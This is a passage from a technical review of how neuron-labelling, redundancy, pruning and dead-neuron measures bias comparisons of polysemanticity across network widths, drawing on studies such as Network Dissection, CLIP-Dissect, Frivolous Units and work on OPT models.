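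But Freiesleben also notes that the same ResNet matched only about a quarter of Broden's concepts. This was the network with the most unique detectors, so the much smaller AlexNet is unlikely to have used up all of Broden. It could have used up the smaller set of labels that its neurons were able to match. That set depends partly on AlexNet and on the task of classifying scenes, so this explanation overlaps with the two that Bau and colleagues proposed. Labelling the same four layers again with a longer list would be one way to separate them. If coverage still levelled off at 768 neurons, Broden's length would not be the reason.

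### Dividing by width changes the winner

The choice between a count and a share also affects comparisons between architectures. Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divided each count by the number of neurons in the layer, VGG came first.

ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 neurons and VGG's has 512, so ResNet needs four times as many unique detectors to have the same ratio of detectors to neurons. If VGG detected 150 concepts, for example, ResNet would have to detect 600, about half of the concepts in Broden. Because Broden has only 1,197 concepts, a layer of 2,048 neurons can't have a ratio above 58 per cent, while a layer of 512 could in principle reach 100 per cent.

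Zhou and colleagues prefer the count because it better reflects the diversity of concepts in a network. They also note that the count might favour large networks. Both points seem right, and the ratio favours small networks once concepts begin to repeat. Neither ranking isolates the effect of width, because these architectures also differ in depth and design.

### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben calls the 0.04 cut-off surprisingly low and says the researchers don't justify it. Even the best matches they show have an IoU of about 0.3. When a concept and a neuron's marked region are the same size, about 8 per cent of each has to overlap for the neuron to pass. Freiesleben also argues that a neuron represents a concept only if removing the neuron damages the network's handling of that concept. In the researchers' follow-up experiments, removing neurons mostly had small effects.

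But a low IoU doesn't always mean a poor match. The fixed size of the marked region caps the score for large concepts, and Zhou and colleagues note that enlarging a coarse activation map can shift it by a few pixels. They also asked people to check the labels. In AlexNet's fifth layer, people found 194 of the 256 neurons interpretable. For those neurons, raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37 per cent of Network Dissection's labels.

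Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of the criticism in 2017. They reported that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This supports the ranking by unique detectors more than it supports conclusions about width. Every cut-off they tried used the same list of concepts and kept only the best label, so changing the cut-off would not remove a bias caused by the list or by keeping only one label.

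A change of cut-off can also remove the plateau without changing the order of the layers. Suppose a stricter cut-off reduced the share of matching neurons in the earlier illustration from 40 to 10 per cent, with 100 concepts still matchable. Coverage would be about 23 concepts at 256 neurons, 54 at 768 and 87 at 2,048, so it would still increase with width but would no longer level off over this range.

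### Labelling without a fixed dataset

Newer methods don't need people to outline every concept by hand, so a longer list takes much less work. Many use CLIP, a pair of networks trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared space. CLIP can therefore score how well any word fits any picture.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses these scores to label neurons. The method takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against each word. The method then records the neuron's average activation on each image and chooses the word whose scores best match those activations.

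This removes some of Broden's limitations. The images don't have to contain the concept. With a set of images that included no birds, the method still gave the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons in a ResNet-50's output layer. The list can also include words that are absent from the network's training data. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) uses this to find visual concepts outside the training vocabulary of a model of infant learning.

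The researcher still has to supply a list, though, and the list has a large effect. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on output neurons of ResNet-50, where the correct label is known because each neuron stands for one class. They measured how close the chosen label was in meaning to the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Word list | Similarity to the correct label |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
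| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The network's own class names | 0.97 |

Every row used the same neurons and images. The right 1,000 names helped far more than 20,000 common words, but nobody knows the right names for the hidden layers studied in width comparisons.

CLIP-Dissect could introduce another problem for comparisons across width. To avoid giving many neurons the same vague label, its scoring formula penalises words that fit many neurons in the same layer, so each neuron's score depends on the others. If a wider layer has a larger proportion of neurons that respond to dogs, the penalty on "dog" grows, and an unchanged neuron could get a lower score or a different label. Duplicating every neuron would not change the scores, because the penalty uses an average over the layer. The effect follows from the formula, but its size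 in real networks is unclear.

The method also gives every neuron a best word, however bad the fit, so anyone counting labelled neurons needs another cut-off. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. It counts only neurons whose similarity score exceeds a threshold, so the same labels would give a different count if the threshold changed.

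*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) is a more direct successor to Network Dissection. It still compares regions, but replaces the human outlines with the output of a segmentation model, which takes a list of concepts and assigns every pixel in an image to one of them. La Rosa and Gilpin then search for the logical combination of concepts that best overlaps with a neuron's activations. This lets them label a bird classifier's neurons with species and body parts. When they labelled the same classifier using an existing dataset of scenes with human outlines, the results included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. A label can therefore be meaningless even when its score is eight times Network Dissection's cut-off, although the activation ranges differ.

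La Rosa and Gilpin also show how a missing concept affects the result. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not on the list, so the method labelled it "trade name" and "brand name". Adding the missing concepts gave a better match, but a person first had to look at the neuron and notice the problem. If someone refined the list this way while studying only the wide network, the additions would favour that network. A new concept can also take pixels away from an existing one, because the segmentation model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept in a group.

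Other methods use a language model to write the labels, which removes the need for a fixed list, but the labels are still limited by the model's vocabulary. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests vision-language models as sources of candidate labels and uses CLIP-type models to score how well the labels fit. For photographs of skin lesions, it switches to a version of CLIP built for such images. Oikarinen and Weng had warned that their method might not work on specialised material such as astronomical images, because it depends on what CLIP has learned.

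Free-form labels also make it harder to decide when two neurons detect the same concept. If "dog", "brown dog" and "face of a dog" count as three concepts, coverage can keep rising with width even when every new neuron has the same function as an old one. Lists have this problem too. ImageNet, an image collection used to train many classifiers, has 118 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes. The 146 "dog" neurons in the SemanticLens example count as one concept if the list contains only "dog", but could count as dozens if it names the breeds.

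Some newer methods can describe a neuron's hidden second meaning. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) normally gives each neuron one description, but has a variant that keeps several and drops those too similar to the top one (a CLIP similarity above 0.81). *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes another approach, which explains a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

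Gupta and Kumar (2025) score polysemanticity itself in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, sort them into two to five clusters, and test whether the clusters are distinct and easy to name. The naming step uses a fixed list of 1,602 phrases, made by putting 267 concepts into six sentence templates, although they call it open-vocabulary. The list covers fewer than a quarter as many concepts as Broden has.

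For text, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) clusters the passages that strongly activate a neuron and describes each cluster separately. The researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, so each neuron would get the same number of descriptions at every width, however many things it responded to.

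## Removable and duplicate neurons in wide networks

A shared label doesn't show whether neurons do the same job, or whether the network uses them at all. Researchers can study both questions without a list of concepts by removing neurons to see whether the output changes, or by checking whether the activations of some neurons can be predicted from those of others.

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, tested for removable and duplicate neurons at widths from a quarter of normal to four times normal. They used the image classifiers ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), and networks with one hidden layer on synthetic data. Because of hardware limits, they widened only one layer of Inception-v3 beyond normal width, though they scaled the whole network at smaller widths. Wider networks were at least as accurate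 as narrow ones, but in most settings a larger share of their neurons was removable or duplicate. A polysemanticity measure that weights every neuron equally therefore gives these neurons more influence in a wide network.

### Two measurements of surplus

A neuron is prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output. Casper and colleagues measure prunability as the number of randomly chosen neurons they can switch off before the predicted labels of 20 per cent of test images change, taking the best of three random draws.

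A neuron is redundant if its activations are a linear combination of those of other neurons in its layer. To count redundant neurons, the researchers apply principal component analysis to the layer's activations on the test set. This finds the directions along which the activations vary most. If a layer of 100 neurons needs 60 directions to account for 95 per cent of the variance, it has 40 redundant neurons.

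In a convolutional layer, the prunability measurement counts each position in a channel's output as a separate neuron, while the redundancy measurement counts the whole channel as one neuron, so the number of prunable neurons can't be added to or subtracted from the number of redundant ones.

Prunability can also rise with width when no particular neuron is surplus. Suppose 25 equally important neurons vote on a label, 15 for the right answer and 10 against. Removing 12 at random reverses the result about 14 per cent of the time. With 100 neurons split 60 to 40, removing 49 reverses it only about 2 per cent of the time. The wider layer tolerates removal better because a larger random sample of votes is more likely to keep the original majority, even though each neuron has the same role as in the narrower layer.

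The redundancy count has a different problem, which matters more for polysemanticity. It is especially likely to count neurons that cleanly detect a rare feature as redundant. A neuron that switches on for 1 per cent of inputs has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of one that switches on for half of them. Suppose a layer has 10 common detectors and 13 rare ones, all independent and equally strong when active. The common detectors account for just over 95 per cent of the variance, so the method counts 13 redundant neurons, even though none can be computed from the others.

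### Gaining one kind without the other

Casper and colleagues show that a layer can gain either kind of surplus neuron alone. They start with a narrow network and double its last hidden layer in three ways, none of which changes the output:

- **More of both:** They copy every neuron and give the copies outgoing weights of zero. The copies are redundant, and removing them has no effect.
- **Only more prunable neurons:** They add neurons whose activations are unrelated to each other and to the rest of the layer, again with outgoing weights of zero.
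- **Only more redundant neurons:** They copy every neuron but split its outgoing weight into two large weights of opposite sign. An outgoing weight of 1 might become 50.5 and −49.5. The pair together has the same effect as the original neuron, but removing the second one makes the contribution 50.5 times too large.

The earlier layers can be doubled in the same way. A low figure for one kind of surplus therefore says little about the other.

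A wide network can also compute the same function as a narrow one without any surplus neurons. In an example from the paper's appendix, the label equals both the first input and the parity of the remaining *N* inputs (whether an odd or even number of them are on). A network can compute this label with one neuron that reads the first input, or with a layer of 2ᴺ neurons that together detect every pattern in the remaining inputs and all contribute equally. If a wide network used the second method, its neurons would respond to different things from the narrow network's, and removing surplus neurons would not make the two comparable.

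### Growth with each doubling of width

Casper and colleagues define "gain" as the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant neurons increases when width doubles. A gain of 2 means that their share of the network stays constant. The gain was above 2 in every setting except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels.

A gain only slightly above 2 can still change the share considerably. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 neurons are prunable and the gain is 2.3:

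| Neurons in the layer | Prunable | Other | Prunable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 200 | 46 | 154 | 23% |
| 400 | 106 | 294 | 26% |

Over the four doublings in the experiments, the share would reach 35 per cent. Most of the added neurons in this example are not prunable. Casper and colleagues likewise found that the numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant neurons kept growing, but more slowly than the network.

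The gain also depends on the starting share of redundant neurons. If 90 per cent of a layer is already redundant, the gain can't exceed 2.22, because at that point every neuron in the wider layer would be redundant. A gain close to 2 can therefore mean either that the redundant share isn't growing or that it has little room to grow.

For the synthetic datasets that had only 10 inputs, part of the measured gain in redundancy may not come from training. The researchers argue that both gains should equal 2 in an untrained network, because neurons with independent random weights have uncorrelated activations on average, and that any excess would therefore come from training. This seems doubtful for redundancy, because the number of inputs also matters. If a layer receives 10 inputs and has no nonlinearity, its activations can vary in at most 10 directions, however many neurons it has. A layer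 of 32 neurons then has at least 22 redundant ones and a layer of 64 has at least 54, a gain of about 2.5 without any training. A ReLU loosens this limit, but the number of directions needed for 95 per cent of the variance should still level off eventually.

### Effects of initialisation and training data

The scale of the initial weights affects how many of a network's neurons are prunable and how many are redundant. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets without explicit regularisation, using three standard initialisation methods (Glorot, He and LeCun) that draw random weights with different variances. Settings that produced more prunable neurons tended to produce fewer redundant ones. Uniform and Gaussian starting weights gave similar results, so the variance seems to matter more than the shape of the distribution.

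Using the same initialisation at every width may not be a fair control either. The three standard methods reduce the variance as layers widen, but the networks trained on synthetic data started with the same standard deviation, 0.01 by default, at every width. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, warn that a fixed standard deviation can move a network into a different training regime as it widens. In one regime the incoming weights hardly change direction, while in the other neurons tend to gather into groups with similar outputs. The initialisation could therefore account for some of any apparent effect of width on duplicates.

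A network can have surplus neurons without having learned anything general. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets and ResNet56s on randomly labelled images, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Every network of normal width or wider fitted at least 99 per cent of its training set. The number of redundant neurons still more than doubled with each doubling of width. The number of prunable neurons also grew, but in ResNet56 it grew no faster than the network.

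Data augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had only modest effects on these trends. Changes to batch size and learning rate made no visible difference.

### Redundant neurons need not be copies

Suppose one neuron detects cats, a second detects cars, and the activation of a third is the sum of the first two. The three neurons vary in only two directions, so one is redundant, but the analysis does not determine which. Removing the third leaves two clean neurons, whereas removing the first leaves one clean and one polysemantic neuron. In the second case, the network can still recover "cat" by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the third's. The share of clean neurons after removal can therefore be 100 or 50 per cent for the same measured redundancy.

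A search for similar pairs would miss this case. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) calls two neurons redundant when the absolute correlation of their activations is above 0.8. If the cat and car neurons are independent and have equal variance, the third neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with each.

Counts of similar pairs are also hard to compare across widths, because they grow faster than the number of surplus neurons. A layer with two copies of each of 100 neurons has 100 matching pairs, while a layer with four copies of each has 600, even though the number of surplus neurons has only tripled, from 100 to 300. Singh and Sajjad avoid this problem because they compare the same models at different numerical precisions. Full-precision Phi-2 had more correlated pairs than its compressed versions, while Llama-2-7B showed little difference.

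Similarity of meaning is even weaker evidence that neurons are duplicates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* scores a layer's redundancy by finding each neuron's most similar partner and averaging those similarities. The paper warns that a neuron for zebra stripes and one for the stripes of a fish may look alike but have different functions. The score can also rise with width even if neurons are not becoming more alike, because the best match among 2,000 neurons will tend by chance to be closer than the best among 200.

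Xu and colleagues show that two ReLU neurons can be merged without changing the network's output if their incoming weights and biases point in the same direction. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sum of the original neurons' outgoing weights, after adjusting for scale. One can also split a neuron into several without changing the output. But in most trained networks, neurons do not fall neatly into groups that share a direction. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found clear grouping in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first.

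The degree of grouping can also depend on how long training lasts. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a two-layer network of 200 ReLU neurons reached its lowest loss at epoch 447, but the neurons within each group were still moving closer together after epoch 16,000. The same cut-off for duplicates could therefore give different counts at these two times. This may matter less in ordinary training, because Casper and colleagues found that additional training after convergence did not change the trends in ResNet18.

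### Wide layers that repeat information

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found duplication among groups of neurons. They studied a Wide-ResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer has 512 neurons. When they kept only about 100 of those neurons, chosen at random, the network still classified almost all the training images correctly without retraining. A linear map could also reconstruct the activations of all 512 neurons from the subset almost perfectly, and the remaining errors looked like independent noise.

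Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. By their measure, the layer contains about five clones, but this doesn't mean that each neuron has five copies. If each feature had five identical neurons, a random fifth of the layer would miss about a third of the features. Missing only about 1 per cent would require 20 copies of each feature, and 512 neurons could then cover only about 25 features. The neurons could instead carry different mixtures of features, so that any hundred of them are enough to reconstruct the rest. A layer of this kind might have very few near-identical neurons to remove, even though a random fifth of it is nearly sufficient.

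Clones appear only in wide networks trained with weight decay until they make no errors on the training set. Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had little effect on redundancy, but they measured redundancy by counting directions of variance, which is a looser test than checking whether random subsets of neurons can replace the whole layer. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet had no clones, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. It still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images, and half the layer was not enough to reconstruct the rest.

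Keeping the measured layer at the same width doesn't guarantee that its redundancy stays the same, because the width of other layers can also affect it. Doimo and colleagues made the last layer redundant by widening only the layers before it. By contrast, when Casper and colleagues widened a single layer of Inception-v3, surplus neurons became more common only in that layer.

### Effects on polysemanticity figures

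The layer in the earlier example has 100 neurons, 40 of them clean and each detecting a different concept. Suppose the other 60 are mixed. The table shows what happens when the layer gains surplus neurons but the network's output stays the same. Only clean neurons count towards coverage.

| Neurons added | Layer size | Clean neurons | Clean share | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
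| A copy of each clean neuron | 140 | 80 | 57% | 40 |
| A copy of each mixed neuron | 160 | 40 | 25% | 40 |
| 50 mixed neurons with no effect on the output | 150 | 40 | 27% | 40 |
| 50 clean neurons for new concepts, with no effect on the output | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90 |

Copies of clean neurons raise the count and the share but leave coverage unchanged. Copies of mixed neurons lower the share. Prunable neurons can move the figures in either direction, because the figures then count responses that the network hardly uses. Even coverage can rise without any change in what the network does, as the last row shows.

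The direction of the bias depends on whether surplus neurons tend to respond to one feature or several. Casper and colleagues suspected that surplus neurons would make wide networks less interpretable, because prunable neurons might represent nothing useful for the task and redundant ones might combine several features. They tested this indirectly, by generating images that strongly activate individual neurons. They compared ResNet18 at a quarter of and four times its normal width, and Inception-v3 at a quarter of its normal width and at normal width.

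The researchers used total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, as a proxy for interpretability, assuming that smoother images were more interpretable. Of the 16 layers tested, the narrow network's images were clearly smoother in five and the wide network's in two (one-sided *p* below 0.025 or above 0.975). The same test on the images' Fourier transforms favoured the narrow network in two layers and the wide network in two. Seven clear differences out of 16 is more than chance would normally produce, but they did not consistently favour either network.

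This is weak evidence about polysemanticity. A monosemantic neuron that detects fur or wire mesh should produce a rough image, while a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might produce a smooth image of only one of them. The study also sampled only eight neurons per layer. In the first block of ResNet18, that is half of the narrow layer's 16 channels but about 3 per cent of the wide layer's 256. The study did not test whether the sampled neurons were prunable or redundant, so the result can't show how surplus neurons affect interpretability.

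Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found that removing surplus weights from a trained network didn't make its neurons more interpretable. They repeatedly removed a fifth of the weights in a ResNet-50 and retrained the rest from an early point in training. They then applied Network Dissection to 2,048 neurons in its later layers, with an IoU cut-off of 0.05. The numbers of interpretable neurons and detected concepts stayed roughly level until only about 17 per cent of the weights remained. Below that, both declined along with accuracy.

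The experiment left the number of neurons unchanged, so it doesn't show the effect of removing surplus neurons. Frankle and Bau suggest that removing whole channels the network never needed could raise the percentage of interpretable neurons without changing the network's interpretability. A narrower network could look more interpretable for the same reason.

### Redundancy in language models

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) ran the closest equivalent of a width experiment in language models. They trained LLaMA-style models in three nominal sizes: 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. Within each size, they varied only the feed-forward width, from one to eight times the embedding width.

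They used two measures to estimate how many directions the activations occupy. The "hard rank" mostly counts the strongest directions, while the "soft rank" gives more weight to weak ones. For example, if one direction carries half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the hard rank is about 4 and the soft rank is 20.

Subtracting each rank from the number of neurons gives a rough estimate of the surplus, although this isn't the 95 per cent test that Casper and colleagues used. The table compares the narrowest and widest layers:

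| Model | Soft-rank surplus, narrowest | Soft-rank surplus, widest | Hard-rank surplus, narrowest | Hard-rank surplus, widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 78.1% | 76.2% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| 130M | 82.4% | 79.5% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 250M | 71.2% | 71.1% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

As the layers widen, the surplus share falls slightly or stays level when measured by soft rank, but rises in all three models when measured by hard rank. Whether wider layers appear more redundant therefore depends on how one counts weak directions, which could include clean neurons for rare features.

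Jha and Reagen conclude that widening mainly adds weak directions, with the hard rank growing more slowly than width. The estimates for all three models point that way, but they are noisy, and none of their confidence intervals rules out proportional growth. In the 250M model, the hard rank was 65 at twice the embedding width, 23 at six times and 80 at eight times, so comparing just two widths could show either a rise or a fall.

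Failed training can also look like an effect of width. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation step to after each block in the 250M model, the narrowest version trained normally, but those with layers 2.67 and 4 times the embedding width collapsed, with almost all of the variance in one or two directions. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was above 1,400, compared with 27 for the narrowest version. Normalising the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse, and the wider models then performed better than the original narrow one.

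Neurons in language models can also compensate for one another's removal without being copies or in the same layer. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all six substantially changed most predictions. When the researchers kept these six neurons and four generally active ones and removed all other feed-forward neurons in those layers, the predictions after "an" mostly survived.

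Tests that remove one neuron at a time would classify all six as prunable, although the model's behaviour depends on the group. Random removal would often miss their importance too, because removing half of all neurons at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of removing all six. Someone who discarded individually prunable neurons before calculating a clean share could lose the ones responsible for this behaviour.

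Conversely, a group of neurons can be enough to produce a behaviour that the model could also produce without it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models and finds that several different groups can be sufficient for the same answer. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of neurons that appear surplus can therefore depend on which questions the researcher asks.

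## Neurons that never or rarely fire, and where the threshold is set

Dead neurons, which never activate on the sampled data, are the easiest surplus neurons to find. Removing them can't change the network's output on that data, so they can all be pruned. Because they respond to nothing, they are neither monosemantic nor polysemantic, but they still add to the size of the layer. Whether a neuron looks dead depends on how much data the researcher collects and how large an activation must be to count as a response. That threshold also affects whether a live neuron looks monosemantic.

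### Dead neurons in the OPT models

The main evidence on how dead neurons vary with model size comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's feed-forward layers use the ReLU, so a neuron is activated whenever its output is not zero. The researchers ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models, from text that included encyclopedia articles, Reddit comments, mathematics problems, code, legal texts and medical abstracts. They called a neuron dead if it never activated on this text.

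In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons were dead. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their living neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of each network.

These results don't isolate the effect of width, because the models also differ in depth. The smallest OPT model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, while the largest has 64 layers of 36,864. Comparing layers by number can therefore mislead. Layer 10 is near the end of the small model, where every neuron is alive, but well inside the sparse first half of the large one.

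The exception in this family is the 350-million-parameter version, which has no dead neurons although both smaller and larger versions do. Voita and colleagues note that it normalises activations after each attention and feed-forward block, whereas the others normalise before. Its lack of dead neurons may therefore be due to a design choice unrelated to width.

A wide layer with 70 per cent dead neurons can still have more working neurons than a narrow layer. In the largest OPT model, the remaining 30 per cent would be about 11,000 neurons. That is 3.6 times the number in the smallest model's entire layer, although the larger layer is 12 times as wide. If spare width reduces superposition, the number of working neurons is probably a better guide to spare width than the layer's total width.

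### Unused neurons or rare patterns

Voita and colleagues offered two explanations for neurons that never fired. The neurons may be unused, with no input able to activate them, or they may detect patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. The researchers couldn't rule out the second explanation, but argued that it would fit their account of the early layers. In their account, early layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough for a large model to dedicate neurons to them. Later layers represent far more concepts per neuron, so they have no spare neurons.

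Which explanation is right matters for polysemanticity because an unused neuron is irrelevant to it, while a neuron that fires only on one rare phrase is about as monosemantic as a neuron can be.

A sample of twenty million tokens can miss rare patterns. If a neuron has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of firing on each token, it will fire twice in the sample on average, and the chance that it never fires is e⁻², or about 14 per cent. The table gives the chance of missing a neuron entirely for other rates and sample sizes.

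| Neuron fires once per | 5 million tokens | 20 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 0.7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 10 million tokens | 61% | 14% | almost 0% |
| 100 million tokens | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Voita and colleagues would usually have counted a neuron in the bottom row as dead. But OPT's training data contained about 180 billion tokens, so the neuron could have fired about 1,800 times during training, which might well be enough for it to learn something.

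The calculation also underestimates the chance of missing a neuron, because rare patterns tend to cluster. A neuron that detects a term from maritime law may fire ten times in one document and then not again for a hundred million tokens. Its average rate is still one in ten million, but a sample of 20 million tokens would miss it about 82 per cent of the time.

If neurons in larger models fire less often, a sample of fixed size will miss more of them. Suppose every neuron in a small model fires once per million tokens and every neuron in a large model fires once per 20 million. In a sample of 20 million tokens, practically none of the small model's neurons would look dead, but about 37 per cent of the large model's would, even though neither model has an unused neuron. Voita and colleagues found that the layers with the most dead neurons were also those where living neurons fired most rarely.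 This would be expected if many of the "dead" neurons do fire, but very rarely, though it doesn't rule out truly unused neurons.

Voita and colleagues found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. A sample taken from the middle of long documents would make these neurons look dead. For many other neurons, the start-of-text marker accounted for most activations, so the researchers ignored it when searching for neurons that detect specific words.

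### What dead neurons do to a monosemantic share

Suppose 70 per cent of a layer's neurons are dead and 10 per cent of all its neurons are monosemantic. Then 10 of every 30 living neurons, or 33 per cent, are monosemantic. The table compares this layer with a narrower one that has no dead neurons.

| | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Dead neurons | 0 | 2,800 |
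| Monosemantic neurons | 200 | 400 |
| Share of all neurons | 20% | 10% |
| Share of living neurons | 20% | 33% |

The wide layer looks half as monosemantic as the narrow one if dead neurons count, but considerably more monosemantic if they don't. Excluding them assumes that they are unused. If all 2,800 were clean detectors of rare patterns, the true monosemantic share in the wide layer would be 80 per cent. The same measurements are therefore compatible with any share from 10 to 80 per cent, depending on how many of the dead neurons are such detectors.

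Results from OPT involve this choice. Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens it takes to account for 95 per cent of each neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of the living neurons in the first half of the network. In a layer where 70 per cent of the neurons are dead, the proportion of all neurons would be less than a third as large.

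The researchers also counted "token detectors", neurons that respond almost every time one of a few tokens appears and almost never otherwise. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The number of token detectors grew with model size and reached 5,351 in the largest model, which is only about 0.2 per cent of its 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. The smallest model has one sixty-fourth as many neurons, so it would need just 84 token detectors to have the same share.

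### Models without exact zeros

Most recent language models don't use the ReLU, which makes "never activates" harder to define. The output of the GELU, a common smooth alternative, is almost never exactly zero. An input of −1 gives about −0.16, and an input of −3 gives about −0.004. In gated layers such as SwiGLU, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, one of which can be strongly negative, so a large negative output can be a strong response.

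Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, compared four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model family that uses the GELU, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. They gave the models test questions in ten languages and called a neuron "non-activated" on a question if its value was zero or below at the last token in all ten. They found no clear pattern with size, except that the largest model had more non-activated neurons in its upper layers. In OPT, by contrast, the dead neurons were in the lower half. Wang and colleagues saw a possible sign that larger models are sparser, but warned that the range of sizes was too small to rely on.

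Counting every non-activated neuron as dead would greatly overstate the number of dead neurons, because most non-activated neurons activate on other questions or at other tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, about 77 per cent of neurons were non-activated on a typical question in a task that asked whether one sentence followed from another. On a different task, about capital cities, fewer than 10 per cent of the non-activated neurons stayed that way across all the questions, and fewer than 0.8 per cent stayed inactive at every token of a single input.

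Non-activated neurons can also affect the output. When Wang and colleagues set them to zero, accuracy on the sentence task in English fell from 53.8 to 36.6 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent after they zeroed a random 75 per cent of neurons. Both results are too close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing to show which removal did more damage. The difference was clearer on a second task, which tested whether the model used newly supplied facts. English accuracy fell from 96.2 to 36.1 per cent without the non-activated neurons and to 11.1 per cent without a random 75 per cent. The non-activated neurons mattered less than average but were still useful. Their small negative values may have carried information, or the intervention may have removed useful activity at earlier tokens.

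The activation function can also change how many neurons are important at a fixed width. In the networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues, the ReLU layer had far more important neurons than the layers with smooth or gated activations. Someone comparing a narrow ReLU model with a wide SwiGLU model could therefore easily confuse the effect of the activation function with the effect of width.

### Dormancy and the layer average

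One way to avoid requiring exact zeros is to compare each neuron with the rest of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for networks that learn from rewards, mostly by playing Atari games. They take the average absolute activation of a neuron over many inputs and divide it by the average for its layer:

*s*ᵢ = mean |*h*ᵢ| / (average of mean |*h*ₖ| over all neurons *k* in the layer)

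A neuron is dormant if its score *s*ᵢ is at or below a threshold τ. The first measurements used τ = 0, which picks out neurons that never activate, and later experiments used 0.025 or 0.1.

The paper describes the scores as adding up to 1 within a layer, but its formula makes them average 1. This matters when widths vary. If the scores added up to 1, the average score in a layer of 500 neurons would be 0.002, and doubling the width would halve it. Almost the whole layer would then count as dormant at a threshold of 0.025.

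Even with the right formula, dead neurons raise the scores of living ones, because they lower the layer average that each neuron's activation is divided by. Suppose the average activation in a layer of 100 living neurons is 1. A neuron with an average activation of 0.08 scores 0.08, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1. Adding 100 dead neurons halves the layer average to 0.5 and doubles the neuron's score to 0.16, so it no longer counts as dormant, although its activations haven't changed. In a layer that is 70 per cent dead, every living neuron's score is 3.3 times what it would be without the dead neurons. At τ = 0.1, a living neuron then counts as dormant only if its activity is at most 3 per cent of the average for living neurons, rather than 10 per cent.

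If the dormancy threshold is set relative to a layer's average activation, dead neurons lower the threshold by lowering that average. When the wide layer has a larger share of dead neurons than the narrow one, its living neurons are therefore held to a looser standard. Researchers can avoid this by removing the dead neurons before calculating the average.

The score also doesn't separate neurons that fire weakly from neurons that fire rarely. Suppose most neurons in a layer fire on half of all inputs, with an average strength of 1 when they fire. Another neuron fires just as strongly, but only on the 1 per cent of inputs that contain a bicycle. Its average activation over all inputs is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the others, so its score is about 0.02 and it counts as dormant at τ = 0.025. Discarding dormant neurons would remove this clean bicycle detector.

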